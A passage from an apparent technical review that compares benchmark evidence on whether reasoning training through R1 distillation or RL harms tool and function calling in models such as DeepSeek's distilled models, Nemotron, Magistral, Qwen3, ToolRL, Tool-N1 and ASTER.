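The second column shows a bigger problem for the claim that reasoning training erodes tool use. None of the four distilled models started from the instruction-tuned model listed beside it. Three started from general base models, which had only been pretrained, and the 1.5B model started from a base model specialized in mathematics. A fifth distilled model, Qwen 7B, also started from a mathematics model. Alibaba and Meta (the developer of Llama) turned their own base models into chat models with further training, but DeepSeek's distilled models never received that training.

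The gaps in the table may therefore come from tool training that the distilled models missed. Only a comparison with the base models' own scores could show that distillation weakened tool use, and it might even have improved it. I know of no such scores in either company's paper, and they'd be awkward to collect because a base model hasn't learned to answer in a chat format.

A better experiment would fine-tune two copies of the same base model, one on R1's reasoning and the other on ordinary chat data with the tool transcripts removed. If both copies called tools badly, the missing transcripts would be the cause. If only the copy trained on reasoning did, the cause would be the long chains of thought.

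Without that experiment, the evidence is indirect. The distilled models also do poorly on tasks that don't involve tools. On Multi-IF, which tests whether a model keeps following instructions over several turns, the distilled Qwen 32B scored 31.3 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 63.2. The distilled Llama 8B scored 27.0 against 52.1. A model that can't keep track of instructions across a conversation will struggle with BFCL v3's multi-turn items, however well it writes a single call. These results fit a general lack of chat training better than specific damage to tool calling. QwQ-32B, the Qwen team's own reasoning model of the same size, scored 66.4 on BFCL v3, which shows that long reasoning alone doesn't limit a 32B model to 53.5.

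### The 70B model, before and after

Only one of the six distilled models allows a real before-and-after comparison. DeepSeek built its 70B model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was already a finished chat model. NVIDIA (2025), in *Llama-Nemotron*, tested both on BFCL V2 Live, the single-turn items that came from users:

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | After distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
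| BFCL V2 Live | 60.4 | 65.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.1 | 85.1 |
| MATH-500 | 73.8 | 94.5 |

The tool-calling score rose by five points, with no sign of tool transcripts in the training data, while the instruction-following score (IFEval) fell by seven. The model may have kept the call format it already knew and used its new chain of thought to choose functions and work out arguments more carefully. The drop in IFEval shows that distillation could do damage, but that damage didn't appear in the tool score.

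This is the best evidence on whether distillation from R1 erodes tool calling, and it goes against the claim, but it covers only one model and one kind of test. NVIDIA also used different sampling settings for the two modes, with a temperature of 0.6 when reasoning was on and always the most probable token when it was off. The published score is a single total, so an improvement on one type of item could hide a decline on another.

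The evidence on multi-turn tool use is inconclusive. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* reports a score of 49.3 for the distilled 70B model on BFCL v3, which includes multi-turn items. That is slightly below the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model about a ninth of its size. But the report has no BFCL v3 score for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and Llama models may simply do badly on this test, since two newer Llama chat models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, scored 45.4 and 52.9. The 70B model was much better than the other distilled models at following instructions over several turns, scoring 57.6 on Multi-IF. Its size may have helped, although going from 14B to 32B raised the distilled Qwen models' score by only 1.5 points. Its chat training before distillation is the more obvious reason.

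The 8B model's deficit also depends heavily on the test. It scores 28.1 points below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BFCL v3 but only 6.5 points below it on NVIDIA's single-turn test (37.8 against 44.3). Much of the larger gap must come either from items outside the user-written single-turn set or from differences in how the two teams ran their tests.

### R1's reasoning combined with tool data

NVIDIA built its Llama-Nemotron models mainly as reasoning models, and they come close to the experiment that the DeepSeek models lack. They start from Llama models and are trained on R1's chains of thought, as DeepSeek's distilled models are, but NVIDIA also included public datasets of function calls. A line in the system prompt switches their reasoning on or off.

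These are the BFCL V2 Live scores in *Llama-Nemotron*:

| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | | 44.3 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B | 37.8 | |
| Nemotron Nano (8B), final | 63.9 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B | 65.5 | |
| Nemotron Super (49B), after SFT | 73.3 | 62.5 |
| Nemotron Super (49B), final | 73.7 | 73.9 |
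| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | | 58.7 |
| Nemotron Ultra (253B), after SFT | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Nemotron Ultra (253B), final | 74.1 | 73.6 |

NVIDIA's 8B model, whose training included tool data, scores 26 points higher than DeepSeek's distilled 8B model. Both belong to the Llama 3.1 family and had R1 as a teacher. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because NVIDIA used far more data and added two rounds of preference training, which teaches a model to favour better-rated answers. But a gap that large shows that a small model can learn R1's style of reasoning and still call tools well.

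NVIDIA describes the function-calling data as part of its material for the reasoning-off mode, but Nano's scores in the two modes are almost identical. The tool use it learned without a chain of thought therefore seems to have carried over to answers with one. If this holds more widely, developers may not need expensive transcripts that mix long reasoning with tool calls, at least for single calls.

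Nemotron Super, which NVIDIA compressed from the same 70B Llama that DeepSeek used, scored 73.3 after SFT with reasoning on but only 62.5 with reasoning off. NVIDIA then gave it a short round of RL for following instructions, followed by RL on human preferences, and the reasoning-off score rose to 73.9. Neither round was aimed at function calling. NVIDIA's researchers speculate that the preference training helped the model make better use of skills it already had. They also merged several checkpoints of this model, which makes the cause of the gain less clear, but an 11-point gain without further tool training is hard to explain if the model lacked the skill after SFT. Testing it at that stage with reasoning off would have greatly underrated its ability.

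Ultra is the only Nemotron model that went through large-scale tool-free RL. NVIDIA used about 140,000 GPU-hours to train it with GRPO on mathematics and science problems, using the same two kinds of reward that DeepSeek used for R1. Between SFT and the final model, its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 66.4 to 76.0 with reasoning on. Its tool score fell by 0.5 points with reasoning on and by 1.3 points with reasoning off.

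If tool-free RL quickly eroded tool calling, the effect should have appeared in a run this large. However, Ultra also had short rounds of instruction and preference training after the reasoning RL. These may have repaired some damage, since they seem to have helped Super a lot. NVIDIA also started the RL from an earlier SFT checkpoint than its best-scoring one, so the "after SFT" row may not be the exact starting point.

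RL in the style of R1 can also teach tool calling directly. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) applied it to tool-calling problems with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. Both scored higher on BFCL than GPT-4o and than models trained by SFT on data from the same sources. The 7B model also gained more than 20 points over its base model on another tool benchmark, API-Bank, and more than 30 on a third, ACEBench. R1's training method therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning to use tools, and whether the model learns this depends on which problems the developers choose.

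### R1-0528 and DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and announced that the new version, R1-0528, supported function calling and JSON output. Later that year, it made a much larger change with DeepSeek-V3.2, a single model with thinking and non-thinking modes.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a problem with R1 that came from its software, not its weights. The software deleted the model's earlier reasoning whenever a new round of messages arrived, so in a task with tools, the model had to work through the whole problem again after every tool result. V3.2 keeps its reasoning until the user writes something new, much as Qwen3's chat template does. It keeps the record of tool calls and results even after that.

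Some agent software still causes the model's reasoning to be deleted, because it sends tool results as user messages. DeepSeek recommends the non-thinking mode for such software. A tester who used the thinking mode there could easily mistake the effect of the deleted reasoning for a fault in the model.

DeepSeek also changed the training. It had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, but needed a model that did both at once. Its researchers began with a system prompt that told the model to run code while thinking, up to 20 times, and to prefer code to reasoning in words. The results weren't reliable, but the model occasionally produced what they wanted, which was enough to start RL.

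The RL stage then used about 85,000 tasks with tools:

| Type of task | Number | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real |
| Solving problems with a code interpreter | 5,908 | Real |
| General tasks | 4,417 | Synthetic |

For the general tasks, an AI agent built 1,827 small environments. For each one, it filled a database, wrote tools for reading it, and set a problem and a program to check the answer. One problem asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, where the price of the second night's hotel limits what the traveller may spend on meals and tickets. Finding a valid plan takes many tool calls, but checking one is easy. The agent then made each problem harder, adding tools if necessary, and the researchers kept only those that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts.

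DeepSeek trained its model on reasoning, tool tasks and human preferences in a single RL stage. DeepSeek's researchers say this avoids the catastrophic forgetting that often comes with training in several stages. So they saw the loss of older skills as a practical danger, and they addressed it by continuing to train the model on those skills during RL.

On τ²-bench, V3.2 with thinking completed 63.8% of the airline tasks, 81.1% of the retail tasks and 96.2% of the telecom tasks. DeepSeek's average, which gives each domain equal weight, is 80.3, almost the same as the 80.2 it measured for GPT-5. The airline score is the least certain, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. DeepSeek had V3.2 play the customer, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with those from tests that use a different model in that role.

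Thinking improved V3.2's results on all four tool benchmarks that DeepSeek ran in both modes. Two of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools.

| Benchmark | Non-thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 77.2 | 80.3 |
| MCP-Universe | 38.6 | 45.9 |
| MCP-Mark | 26.5 | 38.0 |
| Tool-Decathlon | 25.6 | 35.2 |

The model made these gains even though it often checked its own work so many times that it ran out of context. DeepSeek's researchers say the RL training included none of these benchmarks' environments or tools.

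They also tested how much training with one kind of tool helps with another. Starting from V3.2's SFT checkpoint, they ran RL on the synthetic general tasks alone, in non-thinking mode, and scores on τ²-bench and both MCP benchmarks rose substantially. An earlier experimental version, V3.2-Exp, had been trained with tools only in search and coding, and that training did not improve scores on the same three benchmarks. If training on thousands of search and coding tasks doesn't help a model handle an airline booking, there's little reason to expect that training on mathematics problems would. R1 and its distilled models had even less training with tools than V3.2-Exp.

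V3.2's scores don't show how much R1 would have gained from this training, because the two models differ in much more than their tool practice. A closer comparison is between V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale, a variant that DeepSeek trained on reasoning data only, with a weaker penalty for long answers. Running both on the same tool benchmarks would show how well a modern DeepSeek model uses tools when it gets the reasoning training without the tool tasks. DeepSeek's published results for Speciale cover mathematics, programming and science questions, but no tool benchmarks.

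## Magistral and Qwen3: function calling that survived reasoning training

Mistral's first reasoning models provide a cleaner before-and-after test of tool-free RL than NVIDIA's Ultra, which went through rounds of instruction and preference training between that RL and its final score. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang et al., 2025) describes training Magistral Medium from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, a finished chat model that could already call tools. Mistral used RL alone, with no reasoning examples from another model, and measured function calling before and after.

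### Magistral Medium

The run used 38,000 math problems and 35,000 programming problems, all with answers that software could check. Most of the reward depended on a correct answer, and a small part depended on format. The prompt offered no tools. As the model improved, the researchers gave it harder problems and raised the length it could write without penalty from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Magistral also drops the KL penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. It argues that the model drifts a long way even with the penalty, so the penalty doesn't justify the compute needed to run the copy. This makes the training a hard test for tool calling, because the reward never depended on a call and no penalty kept the model close to its earlier behavior.

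The first test in the table, AIME, is an American mathematics competition for school students.

| Test | Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral Medium |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.8 | 73.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 29.1 | 59.4 |
| Function calling (Mistral's internal test) | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| IFEval (Mistral's internal version) | 86.8 | 87.4 |

The function-calling score barely moved while the mathematics score rose by 47 points, which suggests that better reasoning doesn't have to come at the expense of tool calling. The model also improved at another skill it hadn't practised. Its score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, rose by 5 points to 70, although none of the training problems contained an image.

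DeepSeek's distilled 70B model, which also started from a finished chat model, lost seven points on IFEval. Magistral Medium lost none, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. Their explanation fits less well, because they attribute RL's advantage to small changes in the model's output probabilities, whereas Mistral's researchers describe the changes under GRPO as substantial. Mistral doesn't quantify these changes, though, and a model could change a lot on mathematics prompts but little on prompts that list tools.

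Mistral's researchers also looked at how the weights of a smaller, 24-billion-parameter model changed during RL. They found the two directions in which its checkpoints differed most. Moving the weights along one of them made the outputs longer, and the reward rose roughly with the logarithm of their length. So RL may mostly have taught the model to think for longer, which would help explain why its other skills survived. But this method picks out only the largest changes, so it could miss smaller ones, and a small change could be enough to spoil a JSON object.

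### What Mistral did not measure

Mistral hasn't published its function-calling test or said how many items it has, and warns that the scores aren't comparable with public ones. If the test had 1,000 items, each score would have a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. The result rules out a large drop in whatever the test measures, but a real loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed.

The test also produces a single total, and Mistral reports neither the tool initiation rate nor restraint. The model could have become less likely to call a tool when a call was optional, or more likely to call one that didn't fit. Neither change would show up if every item in the test clearly required a call. The result is good evidence that Magistral Medium can still write a correct call, but weak evidence about when it will make one.

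Mistral trained Magistral Small, its 24B model, by fine-tuning Mistral Small 3 Instruct on reasoning written by Magistral Medium and then running RL. As an extra precaution, the researchers made 10% of the fine-tuning data general instruction examples to preserve abilities other than reasoning. This suggests they saw more risk in this fine-tuning than in RL. They didn't report a function-calling score for Magistral Small or train a version without the general examples, so it isn't clear whether the precaution helped.

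Mistral has the models for a better experiment. It trained one copy of the 24B model with SFT alone and another with RL alone, and they scored 65.4 and 65.8 on AIME 2024. Because these scores are so close, testing both models on function calling would show which method harms function calling more for the same gain in reasoning. Mistral also fine-tuned Mistral Medium 3 on about 1.3 million solutions by DeepSeek-R1, taken from open datasets, before running RL on it. Comparing that model with Magistral Medium would test distillation from R1 against pure RL from the same starting point. Mistral published no function-calling score for any of these models.

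### Qwen3's four training stages

The Qwen team tested one model at three points in its training, which shows more of the path than Mistral's two scores do. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, only the two largest models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, went through all four stages of training after pretraining:

1. **Cold start.** The team fine-tuned the model on a small set of long solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science. QwQ-32B wrote the solutions.
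2. **Reasoning RL.** The model practised on 3,995 difficult problems with checkable answers. On the largest model, 170 steps of this training raised the AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1.
3. **Thinking mode fusion.** The team fine-tuned the model on answers with and without thinking. The Stage 2 model wrote the thinking examples itself, so that this round of SFT wouldn't damage its reasoning.
4. **General RL.** The model practised more than 20 kinds of task. In the tool tasks, it made calls, received real results and continued over several turns.

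The team mentions tool use only in its description of Stage 4. These are the scores of Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages:

| Test | Stage 2, thinking | Stage 3, thinking | Stage 3, non-thinking | Stage 4, thinking | Stage 4, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 61.5 | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| ToolUse (in-house) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 73.2 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
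| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 28.5 | 81.4 | 31.0 |

The most surprising result is the model's score of 69.0 on BFCL v3 straight after reasoning RL, before the tool training of Stage 4. The later stages added only 1.3 points. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B, which also had a long chain of thought and no known tool training, scored more than 15 points lower. The Qwen3 model may have learned function calling in pretraining, for which the team generated trillions of tokens of synthetic text, including instructions and code. The solutions written by QwQ-32B may also have helped. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

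They also don't include a score from before Stage 2, the reasoning RL, so that stage could have lowered the BFCL score. A large drop seems unlikely, since the finished model reached only 70.3 even after all its tool training.

The Stage 2 model looks weaker on the in-house ToolUse test, which scores whether the model recognises what the user wants, writes the call in the right format and fills in the parameters correctly, in single-turn and longer tasks. The model gained 22 points on this test between Stage 2 and Stage 4. Seven of those points came in Stage 3, whose listed data covers instruction following, writing, translation and other general tasks but no tools. Its IFEval score rose by five points in the same stage, so part of the model's trouble with tools was probably trouble with following instructions, much as NVIDIA saw with Nemotron Super.

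The other 15 points came with the tool practice in Stage 4. That gain fits a model that hadn't yet learned this kind of tool use just as well as one that reasoning RL had damaged, though someone who tested only the Stage 2 model on ToolUse might have concluded that it was damaged. The in-house test may also resemble the team's own training tasks more closely than BFCL does, which would exaggerate the gain.

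Qwen3 lost some reasoning performance between Stage 2 and Stage 4, dropping 2.4 points on AIME 2024 and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. The Qwen team suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skill at hard problems, but accepted the loss in exchange for a more versatile model.

### Thinking on and off

The Qwen team ran BFCL v3 on every finished Qwen3 model in both modes. The last column gives the score of the nearest chat model from the previous generation, which had no long reasoning training.

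| Qwen3 model | Thinking | Non-thinking | Qwen2.5-Instruct of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 70.3 | 63.0 | 62.8 (32B) |
| 14B | 70.4 | 61.5 | 58.7 (14B) |
| 8B | 68.1 | 60.2 | 55.8 (7B) |
| 4B | 65.9 | 57.6 | 50.4 (3B) |
| 1.7B | 56.6 | 52.2 | 47.8 (1.5B) |
| 0.6B | 46.4 | 44.1 | |

Thinking raised the score at every model size, by about 2 points for the smallest model and 7 to 9 for the mid-sized ones. The largest model scored 70.8 with thinking and 68.0 without. A chain of thought before the call therefore seems to help on this test.

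But part of the gap may come from the settings. In non-thinking mode, the team used a presence penalty of 1.5, which makes a model less likely to repeat any token it has already used. Tool calls often need that repetition. Two parallel calls to a weather function, for example, contain the same function name, field names and punctuation. The team didn't apply this penalty to BFCL in thinking mode, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to non-thinking mode. On the in-house ToolUse test, the finished 32B model did slightly better without thinking.

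Even a fair comparison of modes couldn't replace a comparison of checkpoints from before and after reasoning training, because both modes use weights that have been through that training. If the training had lowered function-calling scores by ten points in both modes, switching thinking on would still raise the score by seven. Qwen3-32B had no non-thinking mode until Stage 3.

The models from 0.6B to 14B provide even less of a before-and-after test, because the team distilled them from larger models instead of putting them through the four stages. Their scores show that a student can learn reasoning and tool calling together from a teacher that has both. DeepSeek's distilled models had a teacher with strong reasoning and, by its developers' account, weak function calling.

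The last column is more useful for finding lasting damage to the weights. With thinking off, each Qwen3 model does at least as well as the older chat model beside it. The 32B row is weak evidence either way. Qwen3 beats its predecessor there by only 0.2 points despite better pretraining and a round of tool RL, which could mean that the tool training had to repair some harm. But the presence penalty worked against Qwen3 here too, and the team could take the better of two calling formats for the older models while using only native calling for Qwen3.

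QwQ-32B also beats Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, by 66.4 to 62.8, but this isn't a test of tool-free RL, because the model learned tool use as well as reasoning. Alibaba said in its announcement that the team had built in agent-related abilities so that the model could use tools and adapt its reasoning to feedback. Alibaba Cloud lists better agent performance and instruction following among the gains.

### RL that rewards correct calls

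Two other projects used RL to train tool calling itself. Their results show whether RL with a written chain of thought is compatible with tool use, but not whether training on mathematics harms it.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained four small chat models on 4,000 examples from existing tool-use datasets. Each example has a known correct call. The model thinks, then writes a call or a reply, and a program scores the result. A response in the right format earns 1 point. The call itself earns between −3 and 3, depending on how much of it matches:

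$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{\text{matches found}}{\text{matches possible}} - 3$$

For example, the correct call for a request for tomorrow's temperature in San Francisco has one function name, one set of parameter names (`location` and `date`) and two values, which makes four possible matches. If the model gets everything right except the date, it has three of the four and earns $6 \times 3/4 - 3 = 1.5$. With the point for format, its reward is 2.5 out of a possible 4.

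The table gives overall accuracy on BFCL v3. The last column contains the Qwen team's own scores for the same starting models.

| Starting model | Before | After SFT on the same examples | After RL | Starting model, as tested by the Qwen team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 | 55.8 |
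| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 | |

RL raised every score by at least 16 points. For the Qwen models it also beat SFT, which made the 7B model worse. But the gains are much smaller when measured against the Qwen team's test results, shown in the last column. In those tests the untrained 7B model scored 55.8, less than 3 points below its score after RL, and the untrained 1.5B model scored slightly higher than the trained one. Qian and colleagues tested the untrained models with their own prompt, which requires a field named `parameters` where Qwen models normally write `arguments`. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning an unfamiliar format.

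A second test suggests that the models learned more than the format. Qian and colleagues gave them a web search tool and Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require several facts, and scored only the final answers. The 3B Qwen model's accuracy rose from 52.0% to 60.0%, while its searches per question fell from 1.77 to 1.32. The 7B model improved from 69.6% to 72.0% with slightly more searches.

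On BFCL's irrelevance items, which test whether a model refrains from calling a function when none fits, the 3B Qwen model's score rose from 56.0% to 84.9% after training and the 7B model's rose from 62.7% to 76.7%, but the 1.5B model's fell from 82.5% to 56.4%. Before training, the 1.5B model got only 16% of the non-live calls right, so its high initial score on the irrelevance items probably came from seldom producing a usable call.

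Qian and colleagues also rewarded the models for thinking longer, with a bonus that grew until the chain of thought reached 512 tokens. This cut the 1.5B model's overall score from 46.2 to 33.2 and the 3B Qwen model's from 53.0 to 48.9, while the Llama model gained about a point. The 1.5B model's restraint fell from 56.4% to 4.5%. They conclude that longer reasoning isn't inherently better for tool use and can lead to overthinking.

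That conclusion is reasonable for the overall scores, but something other than longer thinking may have destroyed the restraint. In another experiment, with no length bonus, they reduced the weight of the correctness reward to match the format reward's, and the 1.5B model's restraint fell to 16.4%. When they gave credit only for a perfect call, it fell to 12.2%. This model's restraint seems to have been fragile under almost any change to the reward, including a length bonus.

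*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* used a stricter reward. A response earns 1 if it contains a chain of thought in the right format and a call that matches the correct one in every argument, and 0 otherwise. The San Francisco call with the wrong date would earn 0. Training used about 70,000 examples, drawn from two of the datasets that Qian and colleagues used, and kept a small KL penalty.

On BFCL's single-turn items, the 7B model scored 84.8 and the 14B model 86.0, compared with 84.0 for GPT-4o and 80.9 for DeepSeek-R1. The 7B model gained either about 8 points or about 17, because the developers report its starting score as 77.0 in their main comparison and 67.5 in a later one.

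They also compared training methods on 5,518 examples:

| Training | BFCL, single-turn |
|---|---|
| SFT on calls without reasoning | 81.5 |
| SFT on calls with reasoning | 82.7 |
| SFT with reasoning on half the data, then RL on the other half | 83.2 |
| RL alone | 83.2 |

The best and worst methods differ by less than two points, which is too little to support a strong preference for RL. For tool calling, training on examples of tool calls seems to matter more than which method the developer uses.

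Thinking did help this model. The 7B model's score fell from 84.8 to 81.9 when the developers stopped requiring a chain of thought in the right format. But its responses didn't get longer during training, and the 14B model's got shorter, whereas responses usually grow in training on mathematics. A short chain of thought is apparently enough for a model that learns from correct calls.

The two projects got opposite results with partial credit. Qian and colleagues found that it helped all three models they tested, while the developers of Tool-N1 found that it lowered their 7B model's score by one or two points. They attribute the drop to the model collecting easy points without getting the whole call right. Model size may explain the difference. Qian and colleagues ran this comparison on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, with four attempts per prompt. A weak model will often get all four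 calls wrong, and without partial credit it learns little or nothing from them. A 7B model gets enough calls completely right to learn from a stricter reward.

Tool-N1's strict reward requires a call in every response, so the model is never rewarded for declining to make one. The developers' BFCL results cover only items that need a call, so they don't show whether the model became too ready to use unsuitable tools.

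## Reasoning models offered a code interpreter or a search engine

In most of the function-calling tests described so far, the model clearly should make a call. A code interpreter is less clearly needed for a mathematics problem, which a strong reasoning model can often solve by itself. Some of the steepest falls in tool use come from this setting, but they are hard to judge because a model that gets the right answer without running any code has arguably done nothing wrong.

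### A thinking model that stopped running code

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a Python interpreter to Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small model that always writes a chain of thought. They trained it with tool RL on about 30,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming, and mentioned in the prompt that the tool could help with precise calculation and checking results. The model did well on competition problems from the start but hardly called the interpreter, and the average number of calls fell to zero during training.

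This happened even though the reward, according to the settings Yu and colleagues describe, included a bonus for calls. A correct answer earned $1 + 0.1n$ points and a wrong one $-1 + 0.1n$, where $n$ is the number of calls, up to a limit. Each call therefore added a tenth of a point, while a wrong answer scored two points less than a correct one. A call raised the expected reward unless it lowered the model's chance of being right by 5 percentage points or more. The bonus couldn't reinforce calls that the model didn't make, however. The reward also penalised answers that came close to the length limit, which may have discouraged a model with a long chain of thought from adding code to it.

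Yu and colleagues think the model concentrates on the problem and ignores the part of the prompt about tools, so before RL they fine-tuned it on 3,000 complete solutions in which another model had used the interpreter. It then called the tool throughout RL and did much better than without the fine-tuning, but it only matched a model that started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an ordinary chat model of the same size. Yu and colleagues conclude that chat models make better starting points, because a thinking model has to unlearn reasoning everything out while it learns to use the tool.

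I'm not convinced that the missing calls did much harm here. DemyAgent-4B, the finished model that Yu and colleagues trained from the chat model, scored 70.0% on AIME 2025 with the interpreter. *ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists the original thinking model at 72.7% without tools. The comparison is a bit unfair to DemyAgent-4B, which had about 16,000 tokens per answer, half the usual limit in *ASTER*. Still, the thinking model probably had little to gain from copying DemyAgent-4B's use of the interpreter.

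The number of calls is also a poor measure of how well a model uses a tool. Among the models Yu and colleagues trained, the strongest thought for longer and made fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeeded. The weaker models called often and failed more.

*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) provides some evidence that reasoning models can still write code even when they neglect to. Given an interpreter, the models in this study tended to work through a calculation in words and run code only afterwards, to verify it. They also often redid the calculation in words instead of relying on the code's output. When a model began a long manual calculation, the researchers inserted a sentence suggesting Python, followed by the marker that opens a block of code, and let the model continue. They kept the resulting solutions that had correct answers and showed neither habit. The marker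 opens the code block but doesn't supply the code, so a model that goes on to a correct solution must still be able to program. Its reluctance looks like a choice, in the sense used earlier, rather than a lost skill.

### Five starting points for the same model

Zhang and colleagues named the failure "interaction collapse". A model that used to alternate between reasoning and running code instead reasons at length in words, then runs at most a trivial check at the end.

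To find out what prevents it, they trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 from five starting conditions and kept the RL problems and settings the same. The model made eight attempts at each mathematics problem and could call the interpreter up to 50 times per attempt. Two conditions had no fine-tuning on tool examples. The other three used different sets of examples:

| Starting condition | Tool calls during RL | Accuracy |
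|---|---|---|
| No examples; reward for a correct answer | Stayed minimal | Below ASTER, but not beaten by ReTool or DemyAgent |
| No examples; reward only for a correct answer with a call | Rose, then often fell back to a brief check | Below ASTER |
| ReTool examples | Rose, then dropped to a low level | Levelled off early |
| DemyAgent examples | About four per attempt | Limited, no better than with no examples |
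| ASTER examples | Stayed high | Highest throughout |

The ReTool examples, from an earlier project, are written solutions in which a model replaced some of the calculations with code. The DemyAgent set consists of Yu and colleagues' own 3,000 examples. Most examples in both sets contain only one or two calls to the interpreter. For the ASTER set, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, solve problems with the interpreter. They kept 45,000 solutions with correct answers and no errors in any call. Many of these solutions contain long series of calls.

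The number of examples can't be the main reason for ASTER's success. ASTER had far more examples than its rivals, but the model did even better after fine-tuning on just 4,000 of them, each with at least nine tool calls.

Yu and colleagues found that the DemyAgent examples greatly improved the thinking model's results after RL, but Zhang and colleagues found no advantage over starting without examples. The token limits may explain part of this difference. A model that solves everything in words needs many tokens, and Zhang and colleagues allowed it 32,000 in this comparison.

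In the second condition, an attempt without a call earned nothing, but the reward didn't distinguish useful calls from useless ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that early in training the model gets 80% of problems right by thinking and 60% right by working in code from the start, which it has practised less. Thinking first and then running one line to confirm the answer earns an average of 0.8, working in code earns 0.6, and thinking without a call earns 0. Training quickly removes the answers with no call, so the number of calls rises. It then favours the model's old way of solving problems with a one-line check added at the end, and the model gets little practice at anything else.

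A late check can also repeat the mistake it should catch. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-30B-Thinking-2507, a larger thinking model, on a problem about counting arrangements. The model's written reasoning led to 2420/32, or 75.625, which can't be right because a count must be a whole number. It then made its only tool call, with a program that contained the same faulty assumptions and used integer division, which rounded the result down to 75. The correct answer was 88.

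With the ASTER examples, the model did gain from the interpreter. Fine-tuning lowered its AIME 2025 score from 72.7% to 54.6%, but RL then raised it to 85.0%. On problems from HMMT, a harder university-run competition, its score fell from 48.1% to 43.3% and then rose to 73.3%. This undermines Yu and colleagues' advice to start from a chat model, since DemyAgent-4B scored only 52.9% on HMMT when Zhang and colleagues ran it with a similar token limit.

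Some of the improvement comes from the model's large amount of extra RL rather than from running code. POLARIS-4B-Preview, a text-only reasoning model of the same size, scored 79.4% on AIME 2025 and 58.7% on HMMT, about 6 and 15 points below ASTER. The condition with no examples is a closer control, because that model went through the same RL but hardly called the interpreter, and it also ended below ASTER. So a model that ignores the interpreter may lose little on problems it can nearly always solve, but it loses more on harder ones.

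Even in ASTER's successful run, the model made fewer tool calls per attempt during the first stage of RL, while its accuracy rose. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model cutting redundant calls. Calls increased again when they raised the token limit, but data from the first stage alone might look like the beginning of a collapse.

### Teaching tool use without losing the reasoning

Cheng and colleagues trained the same 4B thinking model and a related 30B model, and called the resulting models TRICE. They measured accuracy with and without the interpreter before and after training, mainly on BeyondAIME, a set of very hard competition problems.

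| Model | Without interpreter | With interpreter | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.3 | 50.3 | 0.07 |
| TRICE-4B | 58.5 | 71.3 | |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0 | 58.0 | 0.00 |
| TRICE-30B | 71.0 | 82.5 | |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct (chat model) | 51.3 | 39.5 | 1.38 |

The untrained thinking models almost never ran code, yet they scored lower when a code interpreter was available. Any harm must have come mostly from the prompt, as it did when Ma and colleagues showed a vision model the description of a tool it couldn't use. With 400 attempts per model, the 4B model's 4-point drop could be due to chance, but the 30B model's 8-point drop probably isn't.

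Reasoning models are evidently not the only models that do worse when offered an interpreter. Cheng and colleagues argue that tool prompts disrupt thinking models in a way that they don't disrupt chat models, but the largest drop in their own table, almost 12 points, is in the chat model. Yu and colleagues recorded an even larger drop in the chat model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which scored 47.4% on AIME 2025 when it reasoned in words and 16.3% when the prompt offered tools.

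The training recipe begins with choosing a teacher, the model whose solutions the student is trained on. Two large open models, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, were almost equally accurate with the code interpreter, but GPT-OSS wrote short snippets that built on earlier results, while MiniMax wrote long, self-contained programs and used the tool less often. Their students showed the same patterns. A 4B model fine-tuned on GPT-OSS's solutions made 29.3 calls per problem, compared with 1.2 for one fine-tuned on MiniMax's. The GPT-OSS student was also more accurate and wrote little more than half as much text.

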